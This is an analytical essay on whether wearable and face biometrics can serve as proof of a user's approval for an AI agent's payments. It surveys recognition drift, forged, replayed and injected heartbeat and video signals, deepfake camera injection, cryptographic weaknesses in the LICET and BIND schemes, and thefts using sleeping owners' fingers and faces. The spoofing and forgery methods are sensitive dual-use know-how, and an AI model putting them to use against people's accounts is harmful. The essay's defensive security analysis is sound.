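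Recognition accuracy falls most steeply over time with gaze data. Grandhi and Samet (2025), in *Evaluating the Long-Term Viability of Eye-Tracking for Continuous Authentication in Virtual Reality*, trained neural networks to tell 407 people apart by their eye movements in a headset. Accuracy reached 97 per cent on recordings from the same round as the training data, but dropped as low as 1.78 per cent on some tasks 26 months later. Adding recent recordings to the training data restored it to above 95 per cent. A system could therefore stay accurate by retraining regularly, but each update needs separate proof of who is wearing the device, or the system may gradually learn to recognise the wrong person.

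The collapse is probably due more to the method than to changes in people's eye movements, though either could lock a user out of their account. *Eye Know You* trained its network to compare recordings rather than pick a name from a fixed list, and found eye movements "quite resilient" after as long as three years. Grandhi and Samet gave their networks raw gaze directions, which may partly reflect how the headset sat on the face that day.

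Smart glasses can also recognise a wearer by bouncing sound off the face. *SonicID* (2024) does this in 0.06 seconds, and in a test with 40 people it accepted 97.4 per cent of genuine attempts and 4.3 per cent of impostor attempts. That false accept rate is 430 times NIST's limit. The paper describes performance as relatively consistent across days and after wearers took the glasses off and put them back on.

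One way to avoid drift is to store no heartbeat. In *PPG as a Bridge* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a phone recognises its owner's face as usual, then keeps the camera running for a few more seconds. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, so the phone can read a pulse from the video and compare it with the pulse that a ring, band or pair of glasses is recording at that moment. If the two match, the same person is probably wearing the device. The method had a balanced accuracy (the average of the acceptance rate for owners and the rejection rate for impostors) of 95.5 per cent with 33 people. After the match, the device only has to detect whether it has been taken off. This design seems more promising than recognising a heartbeat all day, because the face match identifies the person and the pulse only has to link two devices for a few seconds.

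### Exercise, illness and skin tone

Exercise speeds up the heart and changes the shape of the ECG. Earlier studies, mostly with a few dozen people, found that this badly disrupted recognition. In one that Thiebaud and colleagues cite, accuracy fell to about 60 per cent immediately after exertion and recovered to over 90 per cent within a minute. Their own system performed much better, with an equal error rate of 1.7 per cent when it compared heartbeats at rest with heartbeats at peak effort in the same session. Between sessions the rate was 7.8 per cent, with a margin of error from 5.5 to 10.7. Exercise therefore seems manageable for a well-trained ECG system, and a smaller problem than the passage of time.

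There is less evidence on illness. The Marseille patients had a mean age of 58 and were in hospital for heart and lung assessments, so recognition does not require a young, healthy heart. But the study does not break down its errors by diagnosis. Some conditions change the features these systems measure. Atrial fibrillation makes the rhythm irregular and removes one of the ECG's waves, and a heart attack can permanently alter the shape of the main spike, which LICET uses for its identity check. A patient might then fail recognition while relying on an agent to handle their bills.

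Melanin absorbs light, especially green light, so PPG sensors get a weaker signal from darker skin. Shao and colleagues expect their mix of colours to help, but they report no results by skin tone and could hardly have measured a difference with 26 volunteers.

### Why the average misleads

In the doctoral thesis *Security Analysis of Behavioural Biometrics for Continuous Authentication*, Eberz (2018) points out that a false accept rate of 10 per cent can describe two very different systems. In one, every impostor passes a tenth of the checks, so repeated checks soon catch them all. In the other, nine impostors in ten fail immediately and the tenth passes every time. Repeated checks never catch that tenth impostor, whose body or behaviour happens to resemble the owner's.

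Eberz measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same share of the errors and near 1 when a few people account for nearly all of them. For false accepts, touchscreen swipes scored 0.75 and eye movements during writing scored 0.94. *SoK* (2025) applied the same measure to systems that recognise people by how their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals, and also found the errors concentrated on a subset of users.

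Eberz also argues that adding a distinctive feature can lower the average error and still weaken security. The example is pupil width, which separates most people well but consistently confuses those whose pupils are alike. In same-session tests, including it cut the equal error rate from 19.8 to 6.9 per cent and raised the Gini coefficient, which measures how concentrated the errors are, from 0.77 to 0.92. But the thesis's own results count against the example, because the impostor passed every check in about 2 per cent of impostor-and-owner pairs with pupil width, compared with 9 per cent without it. The errors became more concentrated mainly because there were far fewer of them, so the Gini coefficient is only useful alongside the average.

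False rejects are also concentrated among certain users. In the smartwatch study, the share of windows the network recognised correctly ranged from 68 per cent for one volunteer to 99 per cent for another. Eberz thinks this may be preferable to spreading the errors evenly, because a company can offer the few affected users another method. A PIN is a reasonable alternative for someone who can type one easily, but less so for a user with a tremor, who may have chosen the wristband because typing is difficult.

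Published average error rates also tend to be too low. *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication*, the 2017 conference paper behind this part of the thesis, surveyed 25 studies and found that 13 either trained the system on the impostors it would later face or picked training data at random from the whole recording period, which lets a system train on data recorded after the data it is tested on. The first choice made error rates look up to 63 per cent lower, and the second up to 81 per cent lower. Shao and colleagues trained and tested their system on the same 26 people, and do not say whether the test windows came later than the training windows.

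### Lockouts and detection delay

The imagined wristband checks its wearer once a minute, or 960 times a day. If it only just met NIST's limits, it would refuse its owner 48 times a day. If it refused its owner only 1 per cent of the time, it would still cause about ten lockouts a day.

The obvious fix is to lock the device only after three failures in a row. If the failures are independent, the chance that any three given checks all fail is

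$$0.01^3 = 0.000001$$

There are 958 runs of three checks in the day, so the owner would face a false lockout about once every three years.

Real failures are not independent, though. A loose strap or a hard run can spoil every reading for several minutes. Ten failures scattered through the day would cause no lockouts under the new rule, but if running caused ten in a row, the owner would be locked out on every run. The true lockout rate therefore depends on how the failures cluster, which an average false reject rate does not show.

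The rule also gives an impostor more time. Someone who puts on the watch just after a check has three minutes before the third failure, even if the system correctly rejects them every time. An agent that needs five seconds per payment could make 36 payments by then. If the impostor resembles the owner enough to pass half the checks, three failures in a row take an average of 14 minutes, rising to more than 18 hours if they pass nine checks in ten.

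Checking every ten seconds instead of every minute would cut the time to reach three failed checks from three minutes to thirty seconds, but it would use more power, and readings taken so close together are more likely to fail together. A better design would hold each payment the agent requests until the wearer passes a new check, and would still lock the device after three failures. The owner would sometimes wait an extra minute for a payment, but an impostor who failed every check could not pay anyone.

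## Genuineness: forged, replayed and injected signals

A determined attacker can supply a copy of the owner's signal instead of relying on a false accept. In the invoice example, the attacker would send the agent a copy of the owner's calm heartbeat while the owner was asleep or not wearing the wristband.

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the sensor a fake, such as a mask in front of a camera or an artificial heartbeat at an electrode. An injection attack inserts false data after the sensor, for example on the phone that relays the readings. A replay attack uses an old recording of the owner, which can be presented to the sensor or injected after it. A sensor that checks for living skin cannot examine injected data, because that data never passes through it.

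LICET's rule against replay protects the approval but not the readings behind it. Nobody can reuse Monday's approval on Tuesday, but the server accepts readings that the wearable sent earlier, and the time in the approval is the time of the request. If malicious software on the phone resent Monday's readings on Tuesday, the server would issue a new, valid approval based on Monday's heartbeat.

### Copying a heartbeat

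The Nymi Band was a commercial wristband that recognised its wearer by ECG. Its maker stated in a white paper that there was "currently no known means of falsifying an ECG waveform" and presenting it to a recognition system. *Broken Hearted* (Eberz, Patané et al., 2017) tested that claim while Mastercard was trialling the band for contactless payments.

Researchers recorded the heartbeats of 41 volunteers on several devices, including a medical monitor, a phone-based monitor and a band that unlocks when it recognizes its wearer's heartbeat. The same heart produces a differently shaped signal on each device, so the researchers used recordings from about half the volunteers to learn how to convert one device's signal into another's. They then enrolled the other 21 volunteers on the band and tried to unlock it with copies of those volunteers' heartbeats.

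Recordings from the band itself unlocked it for 17 of the 21 people (81 per cent). Two of the other four could not unlock the band with their own hearts after enrolling, so the copies may have failed because of poor enrolment. Using only recordings from other devices, the researchers unlocked the band for 43 per cent of people, and for 62 per cent when they first converted the signals. Cheap consumer electronics were good enough to produce the fake heartbeat.

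These percentages count a person as successfully attacked if any of several attempts worked. That is fair because the band did not limit attempts. It also checked the ECG only once and then stayed unlocked until someone took it off, so an attacker needed only one success. However, the attacker needed the band and the owner's phone as well as a recording. Nymi later stopped giving other companies' apps access to the band's raw recordings, which removed attackers' most useful source of recordings.

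*On the vulnerability of ECG verification to online presentation attacks* (2017) reports even higher success rates. When the attacker had time to prepare, converted heartbeats succeeded 94 per cent of the time against systems that measure particular points on the ECG and 97 per cent against those that don't.

Both attacks are nearly a decade old, but some newer papers claim resistance to copying without testing it. *Lightweight MobileNetV1+GRU for ECG Biometric Authentication* (2025) calls ECGs resistant to replication, but its attack test didn't use copied heartbeats. The test made small, calculated changes to the digital signal to confuse the neural network, and accuracy fell only from 99.34 to 96.82 per cent. A good copy of the owner's heartbeat needs no such changes, because the network is supposed to accept that heartbeat.

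*Exploring Reliable PPG Authentication on Smartwatches in Daily Scenarios* (2025) compares a pulse check with a PIN. The PIN attacker had memorised the owner's PIN, but the pulse attacker used recordings of other people's pulses. In a fair comparison, the pulse attacker would have had a recording of the owner's pulse.

In their smartwatch study, Shao and colleagues consider forging a pulse to be far beyond ordinary attackers. Their watch reads several colours of light, so a forger would probably need an artificial arm that reproduced the owner's blood flow in real time. This argument is reasonable for fakes shown to the sensor, but an attacker who controlled the phone would need only the numerical readings.

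Shao and colleagues also outline two defences. In the first, the watch randomly changes the colour or brightness of its lights during each four-second window and keeps the pattern secret until the window closes. An old recording would then have the wrong pattern. This could also expose old data injected after the sensor, if whoever checks the readings knows which pattern to expect. The second defence uses the watch's motion sensor to look for the tiny wrist movement that each pulse causes. Both seem promising because the wearer doesn't have to do anything, but the researchers present them as proposals and report no attacks against them.

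LICET's liveness check uses skin conductance, which shows that someone's living skin is touching the sensor, but nothing in the protocol establishes that the skin and the heartbeat belong to the same person. An attacker could wear the device on their own skin and feed a copy of the owner's heartbeat to the electrodes. The attacker's other signals would still have to fall near the owner's calm state, which would stop some attempts, though Pereira reports no test of how many.

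### Reading a pulse from a video

Copying an ECG requires a recording from the victim's body. For PPG, a face video may be enough, since a camera can pick up the pulse from the skin. In *Video is All You Need*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) used face videos to attack pulse recognition without touching the victim.

The researchers used a public collection of face videos and fingertip pulse recordings from 56 people. A pulse taken from the face differs in shape from one taken at the finger, so they trained a neural network to convert one into the other. For each victim, they trained the network only on other people's recordings, since a real attacker would not have the victim's fingertip recordings. They then averaged many reconstructed heartbeats to reduce noise.

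When the victims were resting, the recognition system accepted 61 per cent of these reconstructions, compared with 14 per cent of other people's real pulses. It accepted 49 per cent when victims were talking and 57 per cent when they were doing mental arithmetic. But the system was a simulation with an equal error rate of about 14 per cent, which is too high for payments, and the researchers fed the signals directly into its software. The experiment therefore shows that face video contains some of the information that identifies a pulse, but not that anyone could unlock a current watch with a video.

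Video quality made a large difference to the attack, which failed completely on a second collection of videos with lower resolution, fewer frames a second and heavy compression. Li and colleagues recommend that people apply a beauty filter before posting high-quality video, but a similar blur applied to the face in the study's best video only reduced the success rate from 96 to 92 per cent.

*Hiding Your Signals* (2022) proposes a more targeted defence, which adds a false pulse to the face in a video before it goes online. This could protect videos that people publish themselves, but not footage from someone else's camera.

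*Biometric Authentication Based on Enhanced Remote Photoplethysmography Signal Morphology* (2024) uses the pulse in face video to log people in, and argues that this is more secure than face recognition that doesn't check for fakes. That may be true against an attacker with a printed photo, which has no pulse. But if a camera can identify people this way, anyone with a good enough video of them has the signal too.

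The scheme by Liu and colleagues that links a wearable to its owner's phone is better protected against old recordings, because it matches two live pulses and the beats in an old recording would come at the wrong times. They considered a thief who injects recorded pulses into a stolen device, but ruled out precise imitation because people cannot control their own pulse. That reasoning may not cover software that reads the owner's pulse from a live video and forwards it with little delay, since such an attack does not depend on the thief's own pulse.

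### Fake faces and injected video

Attacks on face recognition are much more common, and they matter here because BIND and Vouched use faces to connect a person to an agent. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) explains the usual form of injection. Normally, the physical camera on a phone or computer sends video of the user to the recognition system. An attacker instead uses software that imitates a camera to send either a prepared video of the victim or live video of the attacker with the victim's face swapped in.

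Companies that sell defences against these attacks publish most of the figures on how common they are. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) links deepfakes to one in five biometric fraud attempts and reports a 40 per cent rise in injection attacks over a year. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GenAI and Deepfakes Drive Digital Forgeries and Biometric Fraud*, the same Entrust research found that deepfakes are most likely to be delivered by injection. iProov's *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026) covers attacks on Apple's mobile devices in the second half of 2025.

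An increase of 1,151 per cent could mean a rise from 10 attacks to 125 or from 10,000 to 125,000. Entrust and iProov also see different customers and attackers. Their figures support the claim that injection is growing, but are little help in estimating how many attempts succeed.

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 face-swapping programs and 8 camera-injection programs that people had discussed or advertised on criminal forums and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five of the face-swapping programs could work in real time, and three of those could feed their output into a live check. This part of the review relied on the programs' own documentation and websites.

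Most of the injection programs struggled when a system asked the user for an unexpected action, because the fake responded late. They sometimes got past checks in a web browser but generally failed against modern apps that also look for signs of tampering. The World Economic Forum expected this barrier to weaken soon, and its sample is more than a year and a half old, so its reassuring findings may already be out of date.

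These results show a problem with checks that run in the background. An unexpected request, such as "turn your head to the left", is one of the better defences against a fake, but the user has to notice it and respond, so a system meant never to interrupt the user cannot use it.

A US government test offers some evidence about how well systems detect fakes without asking the user to do anything. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes the trial of 18 systems for the Department of Homeland Security. Six were active, meaning they asked the user to do something, and twelve were passive. Only one passive system met the required limit on accepting fakes, compared with three active ones.

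The successful passive system accepted 1.7 per cent of fakes, rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. One active system accepted no fakes but rejected about 6 per cent of genuine users. Another active system took 23 seconds on average, which would be tolerable when opening a bank account but irritating before every small payment. Good passive detection is therefore possible, but most products probably do not provide it.

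The test covered fakes shown to the camera but not injection. Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that DHS is now extending the programme to AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes.

Another approach is to check evidence outside the video, such as the phone's motion data. A person who takes a selfie moves the phone slightly, while a phone on a stand or a simulated phone on a computer may record no movement or movement that doesn't fit the video. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) tests this approach with stand-ins for real attacks, and acknowledges that this falls short of a full evaluation under the European technical specification for injection testing. An attacker who controls the phone's software might also be able to inject motion data that fits the video.

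### Proving where a reading came from

Attestation addresses injection more directly. The hardware or software that handles a measurement signs a statement about where it came from, and the recipient checks the signature before trusting the data. Pereira defines four levels of attestation for LICET, which differ in how close to the sensor the signing happens.

| Level | What supports the reading | Pereira's example |
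|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; software may simulate it | Development systems only |
| L1 | A statement signed by the phone's operating system | A consumer Bluetooth sensor with Apple's or Google's health software |
| L2 | A key rooted in the device's hardware, which outsiders can verify | Pixel Watch 2 |
| L3 | A protected area of the processor that signs the sensor's measurement directly | None yet in consumer hardware |

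At L1, the phone can attest to the app that sent a heartbeat, but not that the heartbeat came from a wrist. Pereira therefore forbids anyone who relies on LICET from treating L0 or L1 readings as proof of a genuine measurement. L2 is stronger because the device itself holds the key. But if other software on the device can change a reading before the device signs it, a false reading can carry a valid signature, which L3 is meant to prevent.

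This restriction greatly affects LICET as Pereira describes it, because the Apple Watch, the only ECG source Pereira names, supplies ECGs through Apple's health software and so falls under L1. A system built on that watch could run every identity check in the protocol, but under the protocol's rules the result would still not prove that the ECG was recorded from a heart. Pereira also allows other watches that can record an equivalent ECG, so an L2 system may be possible.

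The server must state its level whenever it answers a request, but the protocol sets no minimum level for a payment or any other action. The protocol also doesn't list the level among the contents of a ledger entry, so an auditor reading an entry marked "authorized" could not tell from the entry whether the readings came from secure hardware or a developer's simulation. Adding the level to the ledger would be an easy improvement.

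Researchers are also trying to base trust on the chips themselves. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) combines biometrics with physically unclonable functions, which identify each chip by tiny manufacturing differences.

Even perfect attestation would not have stopped the attack on the Nymi Band. Eberz and colleagues applied a real voltage to the band's electrodes, so an L3 sensor would have signed the fake heartbeat as a genuine measurement. Attestation protects data after the sensor measures it, so a system still needs a liveness check to establish that the signal came from a body.

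### What LICET's proof proves

LICET gives auditors a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets someone show they know a secret without revealing it. The proof is meant to confirm that a valid biometric signature existed for the action, but mathematically it establishes much less.

The proof uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that a computer can add together. Multiplying a known point *G* by a secret number *w* is easy, but working out *w* from the result is infeasible. The server first turns its biometric signature, *σ*, and the intent hash, *h*, into a secret number, and computes a public key from it:

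$$w=\text{SHA-256}(\sigma\,\|\,h)\bmod q,\qquad PK=w\cdot G$$

Here *q* is the number of points in the group. The server then picks a random number *r* and computes

$$R=r\cdot G,\qquad c=\text{SHA-256}(R\,\|\,PK\,\|\,h)\bmod q,\qquad s=(r-c\cdot w)\bmod q$$

It gives the auditor *R*, *c*, *s* and *PK*. The auditor recomputes *c* and checks whether *s·G + c·PK* equals *R*. It always will, because

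$$s\cdot G+c\cdot PK=(r-cw)\cdot G+cw\cdot G=r\cdot G=R$$

The last line holds for every value of *w*. Someone who had never measured a heartbeat could choose *w* at random, compute a matching *PK* and produce a proof for any payment. The proof would pass the auditor's check, which doesn't require *w* to come from a biometric signature.

A Schnorr proof is useful when the auditor already knows whose public key to expect. If a bank has registered a customer's key, a valid proof shows that someone with the customer's secret took part. In LICET, the public key arrives inside the proof, and the auditor has no registered key to check it against. The proof therefore shows only that its maker knew some number and used the intent hash in the calculation.

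Registering the key in advance would not work either, because LICET creates a new one for every approval. If the server instead signed each proof with a permanent key that auditors know, they could tell that the proof came from the server, but they would still have to trust the server's claims about the user's body. Showing them the biometric signature would not change this, because only someone with the server's secret key can check it.

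The ledger has a similar limitation. The calculation that links its entries uses no secret, so whoever runs the server could change an entry and recompute every later link. An auditor would notice only by comparing the new chain with a copy saved earlier. The chain also cannot show whether an entry was false when the server first wrote it.

### Could someone else build a BIND token?

Benjamin and colleagues call the face-locked package that a BIND agent carries "non-repudiable", meaning the user cannot credibly deny creating it. That claim depends on whether anyone else could have made the same package.

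To build the package, a person needs the user's face features, the user's identifier, an agent identity, a scope, and the public keys of the identity provider and the token service. Anyone may have the public keys, and an attacker can choose the scope. The face features can come from a photograph, as they did throughout the paper's experiments. The package contains no signature made with a key that only the user holds.

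Before BIND turns a face into bits, it scrambles the features using a "transformation key" specific to each user, who normally stores the key and presents it as a second factor. An attacker with only a photograph and the public keys would scramble the features differently, and the provider would reject the result. An attacker who also had the transformation key could follow the same equations as the user and produce a package that passes the face check.

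Benjamin and colleagues assume in their tests that an attacker has stolen the transformation key, which is a sensible way to measure how well faces alone separate people. Under that assumption, nothing in the equations distinguishes a package made by the user from one made by somebody with a good photograph of the user. A camera that reliably rejected photographs would help only if the provider could verify that the face features came from that camera, and the package has no field for such evidence.

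The provider's database is another risk, because BIND stores the enrolled face string unencrypted unless the operator adds further protection. The string is already scrambled, so a thief who copied it would not need a photograph or the transformation key. They could combine it directly with a task of their choosing, and the provider would find no wrong bits.

The paper's security discussion is mainly about the risk that someone could work backwards from the package to the user's face. It argues that how hard this is depends on how much face features vary between people and on the error-correcting code. It concedes that two of the three scrambling steps don't protect against this once the transformation key is known. The paper names identity spoofing as a threat but does not analyse the forgery described here.

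A private key on the user's phone could fix much of this. The phone would check the user's face and then sign the agent's identity and scope, and the provider would verify the signature against a registered key. A photograph and the public keys would no longer be enough to forge a token. The design would resemble a passkey, with the face unlocking the private key instead of forming part of the token.

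### A stolen body signal cannot be replaced

In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management announced that hackers had stolen the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people. Unlike stolen bank cards, fingerprints can't be replaced, so those people will remain at risk for as long as any system accepts a fingerprint as evidence of identity.

*Replicating Your Heart* (2018) lists "non-cancellability", the inability to revoke a compromised trait, among the weaknesses of established biometrics such as fingerprints and irises. ECGs share this weakness. Eberz and colleagues point out that a recording of a physiological trait remains valid. They also reject secrecy as a defence because so many medical and fitness devices record ECGs.

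Heartbeats change somewhat over the years, so an old recording may eventually stop working. But a system that still recognises its owner from last year's enrolment will probably also accept a good recording made last year. Frequent re-enrolment would help only if the heartbeat changed enough between enrolments for old recordings to fail, and then the system would also have trouble recognising its owner.

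Cancelable templates are the standard response to the theft of stored biometric data. The system scrambles each user's biometric features with a user-specific transformation and stores only the result. If a thief copies the database, the operator deletes the stolen template, chooses a new transformation and enrols the user again. This works only if the thief cannot reverse the transformation or link the old template to the new one, and if recognition remains accurate.

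BIND's transformation key works roughly as follows. The system adds random numbers to the face features and mixes the results using a large table of other random numbers. It then compares pairs of the mixed values and stores a 1 or a 0 depending on which is larger. Changing the random numbers produces a different string from the same face, so a string stolen before the change no longer matches.

Storing only cancelable templates would reduce the damage from a database breach like the one in 2015. It does not help when the attacker has a copy of the trait itself, such as a photograph or a recording of a heartbeat. If the attacker presents that copy to the sensor, the system applies the new transformation to it, as it would for the owner, and the result matches.

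Using the heartbeat to unlock a replaceable key on a device limits the harm further. An attacker would then need the device as well as a copy of the heartbeat, and the owner could cancel the key after a theft. The thief would still have the copy, though, so the replacement device would need a sensor that can tell a recording from a living person.

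## Presence: being there and paying attention

A live reading from the right person's wrist doesn't show what that person is doing. They could be studying the invoice on their phone, cooking dinner or sleeping. The premise about presence requires the enrolled person to be both there and paying attention, and devices are much better at detecting the first.

### How the web's login standard defines presence

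*Web Authentication* (2026), the standard behind passkeys, separates several ideas that people often confuse. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, made the current version, Level 3, a W3C Recommendation, or finished standard, on 25 August 2026. PPC Land dates the previous version, Level 2, to April 2021.

A test of user presence checks that somebody is interacting with the authenticator, the device or software that holds the user's key. Usually the person touches it, and the result is yes or no. By definition the test involves no biometric recognition, password or PIN, so anyone can pass it. User verification also tries to distinguish one user from another, for example by a fingerprint or by a touch plus a PIN. Even then, W3C treats everyone who shares an authenticator as the same user. If a couple both enrol their fingerprints on a tablet,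 verification cannot show which of them approved a login.

The W3C defines user consent to mean that "the user agrees with what they are being asked", which includes reading and understanding prompts. A touch or a fingerprint is an authorization gesture, and in its entry on consent the W3C says only that such gestures are often used to indicate consent.

Elsewhere, the standard refers to consent more loosely. Its entry on gestures says that a user who makes one "provides consent" for the process to go ahead, and its introduction describes the signed result of a login as proving the user's presence and consent. But an authenticator cannot check whether anyone read the prompt, and its signed reply contains flags for presence and verification but none for consent. The process is also only a registration or a login, so agreeing to it does not mean agreeing to whatever happens in the account afterwards.

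A wristband that reads a pulse while its wearer does nothing would fail even the test of user presence, which requires the user to interact with the authenticator. The standard also allows consent without presence. A website may create a passkey without a prominent prompt if the user has already agreed to have one, and the browser then normally skips the tests of presence and verification.

### What an unlocked watch shows

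Smartwatches rely on a weaker kind of presence. The wearer puts the watch on and unlocks it once, usually with a passcode. After that, as iMore explains, an Apple Watch can stay unlocked as long as it touches skin. Apple's *System security for watchOS* says that a feature called wrist detection locks the watch "soon after" it leaves the wrist.

An unlocked watch is therefore good evidence that nobody has taken it off since it was unlocked, but it does not show who unlocked it. A teenager who knows a parent's passcode can put on the parent's watch, unlock it and wear it all day. The sensor can also be wrong, and Apple warns that a watch may lock while its owner is still wearing it.

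Wrist detection also doesn't show whether the wearer is conscious. iMore's *Apple Watch, Apple Pay, and wrist detection* defends the feature but accepts that it doesn't protect an incapacitated wearer. It argues that the watch is then no more exposed than the person's wallet or car keys. That is reasonable for a watch, which does little until somebody uses it. But an agent that treats the watch as a source of approval could act on its own while the wearer was unconscious.

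An Apple Watch can unlock a nearby iPhone when the owner's nose and mouth are covered, as by a face mask, but Apple requires more than a worn, unlocked watch. The two devices must be within two to three metres of each other, the watch must not be in bedtime mode, and the phone must have been unlocked in the past 6.5 hours. In addition, either one of the devices must have been unlocked recently or the watch must have moved in a way that suggests the wearer is active, "for example, not asleep". When the phone unlocks, the watch vibrates and shows a button to lock the phone again. The watch can never replace Face ID for an Apple Pay payment on the phone.

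The conditions for unlocking a Mac are looser. They include the distance limit and the rule about bedtime mode, but don't require the wearer to have moved. Under Apple's listed conditions, a housemate could open the Mac beside someone who had dozed off on the sofa with bedtime mode off.

### Asleep at the sensor

Just before Christmas 2016, a six-year-old girl in Arkansas pressed her sleeping mother's thumb to a phone, opened the Amazon app and ordered 13 Pokémon gifts for $250. CBS News (*Child uses sleeping mom's fingerprints to buy Pokemon gifts*) and *The Independent* picked up the story from the *Wall Street Journal*. Her parents first thought somebody had hacked their account. They could return only four of the gifts.

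A more serious case took place in Nanning, southern China, in December 2020. A man with gambling debts visited his ex-girlfriend while she was ill, cooked for her and gave her medicine. While she slept, he transferred about 150,000 yuan ($23,500) from her phone. A court later sentenced him to three and a half years in prison, according to Global Times' *Man sentenced to 3.5 years in prison after transferring $23,500* (2021).

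He probably unlocked the phone with her finger, then lifted her eyelids to pass the face check for the transfer. If so, two different biometrics were accepted as her approval of the theft while she slept. Global Times and Business Insider both give this sequence, and Business Insider traces it to court documents seen by a local newspaper. Ubergizmo (2021) wrote instead that he unlocked the phone by lifting her eyelids.

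TechNode (2019) reported another Chinese case, in which two roommates used a sleeping man's face to unlock his phone and took more than 12,000 yuan through WeChat. The phone was cheap, at about 1,000 yuan.

Better recognition or liveness detection would not have helped in these three cases, since every finger and face was alive and belonged to the owner. Each culprit lived with the victim or had been welcomed in, and such people may well be able to give instructions to a household agent. A handful of news stories is too few to establish how common such thefts are.

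The people in these cases had to move a thumb, lift an eyelid or hold up a phone. A wristband takes readings without any such action. If an agent accepted those readings as approval, the girl in Arkansas could have asked it to buy the gifts without touching her mother's hand.

LICET might detect some sleeping wearers by accident, because sleep slows many people's hearts and a large enough drop in heart rate should trigger its manual confirmation. That would not help if the server used readings from before the wearer fell asleep.

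### Checking for attention

Phone makers began checking users' eyes to stop people from unlocking a phone with its sleeping owner's face. Ubergizmo explains that Apple and others require users to look into the camera before face recognition will unlock the phone. Similarly, Apple's Vision Pro headset unlocks an iPhone only if it detects that the wearer is looking at the phone from no more than about a metre away.

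Such checks do catch some cases. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese murder suspect ‘caught by AI software that spotted dead person’s face’* describes a man in Fujian province accused of killing his girlfriend and then trying to take out a loan using her face. The online lender's software found no movement in her eyes, and the company contacted the police. A check for natural eye movement is harder to satisfy than the check for open eyes that failed to protect the woman in Nanning.

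Even a perfect eye check would not establish that the user was paying attention to the payment. Someone reading a friend's message on their phone would pass the check while the agent paid an invoice in the background. Glasses that track gaze could do better by checking whether the wearer had looked at the new account number, but the agent would have to display the number, and the system would no longer approve payments without the wearer noticing. People can also look at a prompt and tap "yes" without taking it in.

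### ZEBRA and the owner at the next desk

Before AI agents, researchers studied users who were nearby but busy with something else in hospitals, where staff share computers and often walk away without logging out. A doctor may then update the wrong patient's record under a colleague's name. Logging people out after a few idle minutes is either too slow or too annoying, and sensors that detect a nearby person are unreliable in a crowded ward. Staff at one hospital put an empty cup over the sensor to stop it from logging them out.

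In *ZEBRA*, Mare, Molina-Markham and colleagues (2014) proposed a bracelet that checks whether its wearer is the person using the computer. The user logs in normally and wears the bracelet on their mouse hand. The computer sorts its input into typing, scrolling and movements between mouse and keyboard. Software uses the bracelet's motion sensors to infer which of these the wrist was doing at each moment, then compares the two sequences. With the recommended settings, the computer logs the user out if fewer than 13 of 21 actions match.

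The method needs no stored record of how the user types, because it compares two observations of the same hand. In a study with 20 people, it verified the right user with 85 per cent accuracy and detected every intruder within 11 seconds. With a more lenient setting, it verified the right user with 90 per cent accuracy but took up to 50 seconds to detect intruders. Mare and colleagues also tested it with the owner close by. With suitable settings, it misidentified an intruder as the owner in fewer than 2 per cent of comparisons when the owner was walking, and fewer than 3 per cent when the owner was writing on paper.

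ZEBRA's designers also tested deliberate imitation by asking volunteers to copy everything a researcher did at another computer. Huhta, Shrestha and colleagues (2015), in *Pitfalls in Designing Zero-Effort Deauthentication*, found an easier attack. To protect privacy, ZEBRA ignores the bracelet whenever the computer receives no input. An intruder can therefore choose which of the owner's movements ZEBRA checks, by typing only while the owner is typing at another desk and giving the computer no input the rest of the time.

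Huhta and colleagues built their own version with an ordinary smartwatch and tried this on 20 people, with members of the research team acting as skilled attackers. Between 40 and 45 per cent of the attackers stayed logged in for the full ten minutes, depending on how many failed comparisons the system tolerated. They could type 20 to 40 words a minute. When the attackers tried to copy every movement instead, the stricter setting logged all of them out by the seventh comparison. Some attackers who could only hear the owner's keyboard also lasted longer than those who tried to copy every movement.

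In live use, the software also misclassified activities outside its three categories, treating walking and standing as typing and a watch lying on a table as scrolling. Huhta and colleagues fixed this by adding categories for being upright and being idle. They also suggested analysing the bracelet's movements continuously, so that the computer could log the owner out if they seemed to be typing somewhere else.

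ZEBRA still worked well against honest mistakes. In a simulation of people who sat down at the wrong computer, the stricter setting logged out 78 per cent after one comparison and all but one person after five. It failed against deliberate attackers because they could choose when the system compared the signals. An agent that requests a wristband reading before each payment can also choose when the comparison happens. An attacker who controlled the agent could wait until the owner was wearing the band, or keep requesting readings until one passed.

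### When the agent presses the keys

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, pointed out in April 2026 that existing authentication models assume a human interacts directly with a service. When a payment needed a person to make it, the owner's presence helped show who had made it. If the owner was at the keyboard when the payment went through, the owner had probably typed it, and if the owner was out, somebody else had.

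If an agent's clicks reached the computer as ordinary mouse and keyboard input, ZEBRA would detect a mismatch with the owner's wrist movements and log the owner out. If the agent paid through a direct connection to the bank, ZEBRA would have no input to compare and would do nothing.

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that tasks can continue in the background after the user leaves the conversation, and pause when ChatGPT needs information or confirmation. The browser could not sign in to websites at launch, but MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that it now can. The agent pauses while the user signs in, then resumes, and saved cookies let it return to the same session later. The user's presence at sign-in therefore does not show that they are present when the agent returns.

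OpenAI gave more weight to presence in an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, which it has since withdrawn. The product's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, describes a "watch mode" that required the user's supervision on certain sites, and VentureBeat reported that this mode paused the agent when the user became inactive. This is a sensible safeguard for a risky website, although a user can be active without watching the agent. It also loses much of the benefit of delegation, since the user has to stay for the whole task.

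For the bill-paying agent, presence alone is almost useless as evidence of approval. Suppose the owner wears the band for 16 hours a day and invoices arrive at random times. The agent will find the band on the owner's wrist for two-thirds of invoices, whether genuine or forged, so a successful check does not change the odds that an invoice is forged.

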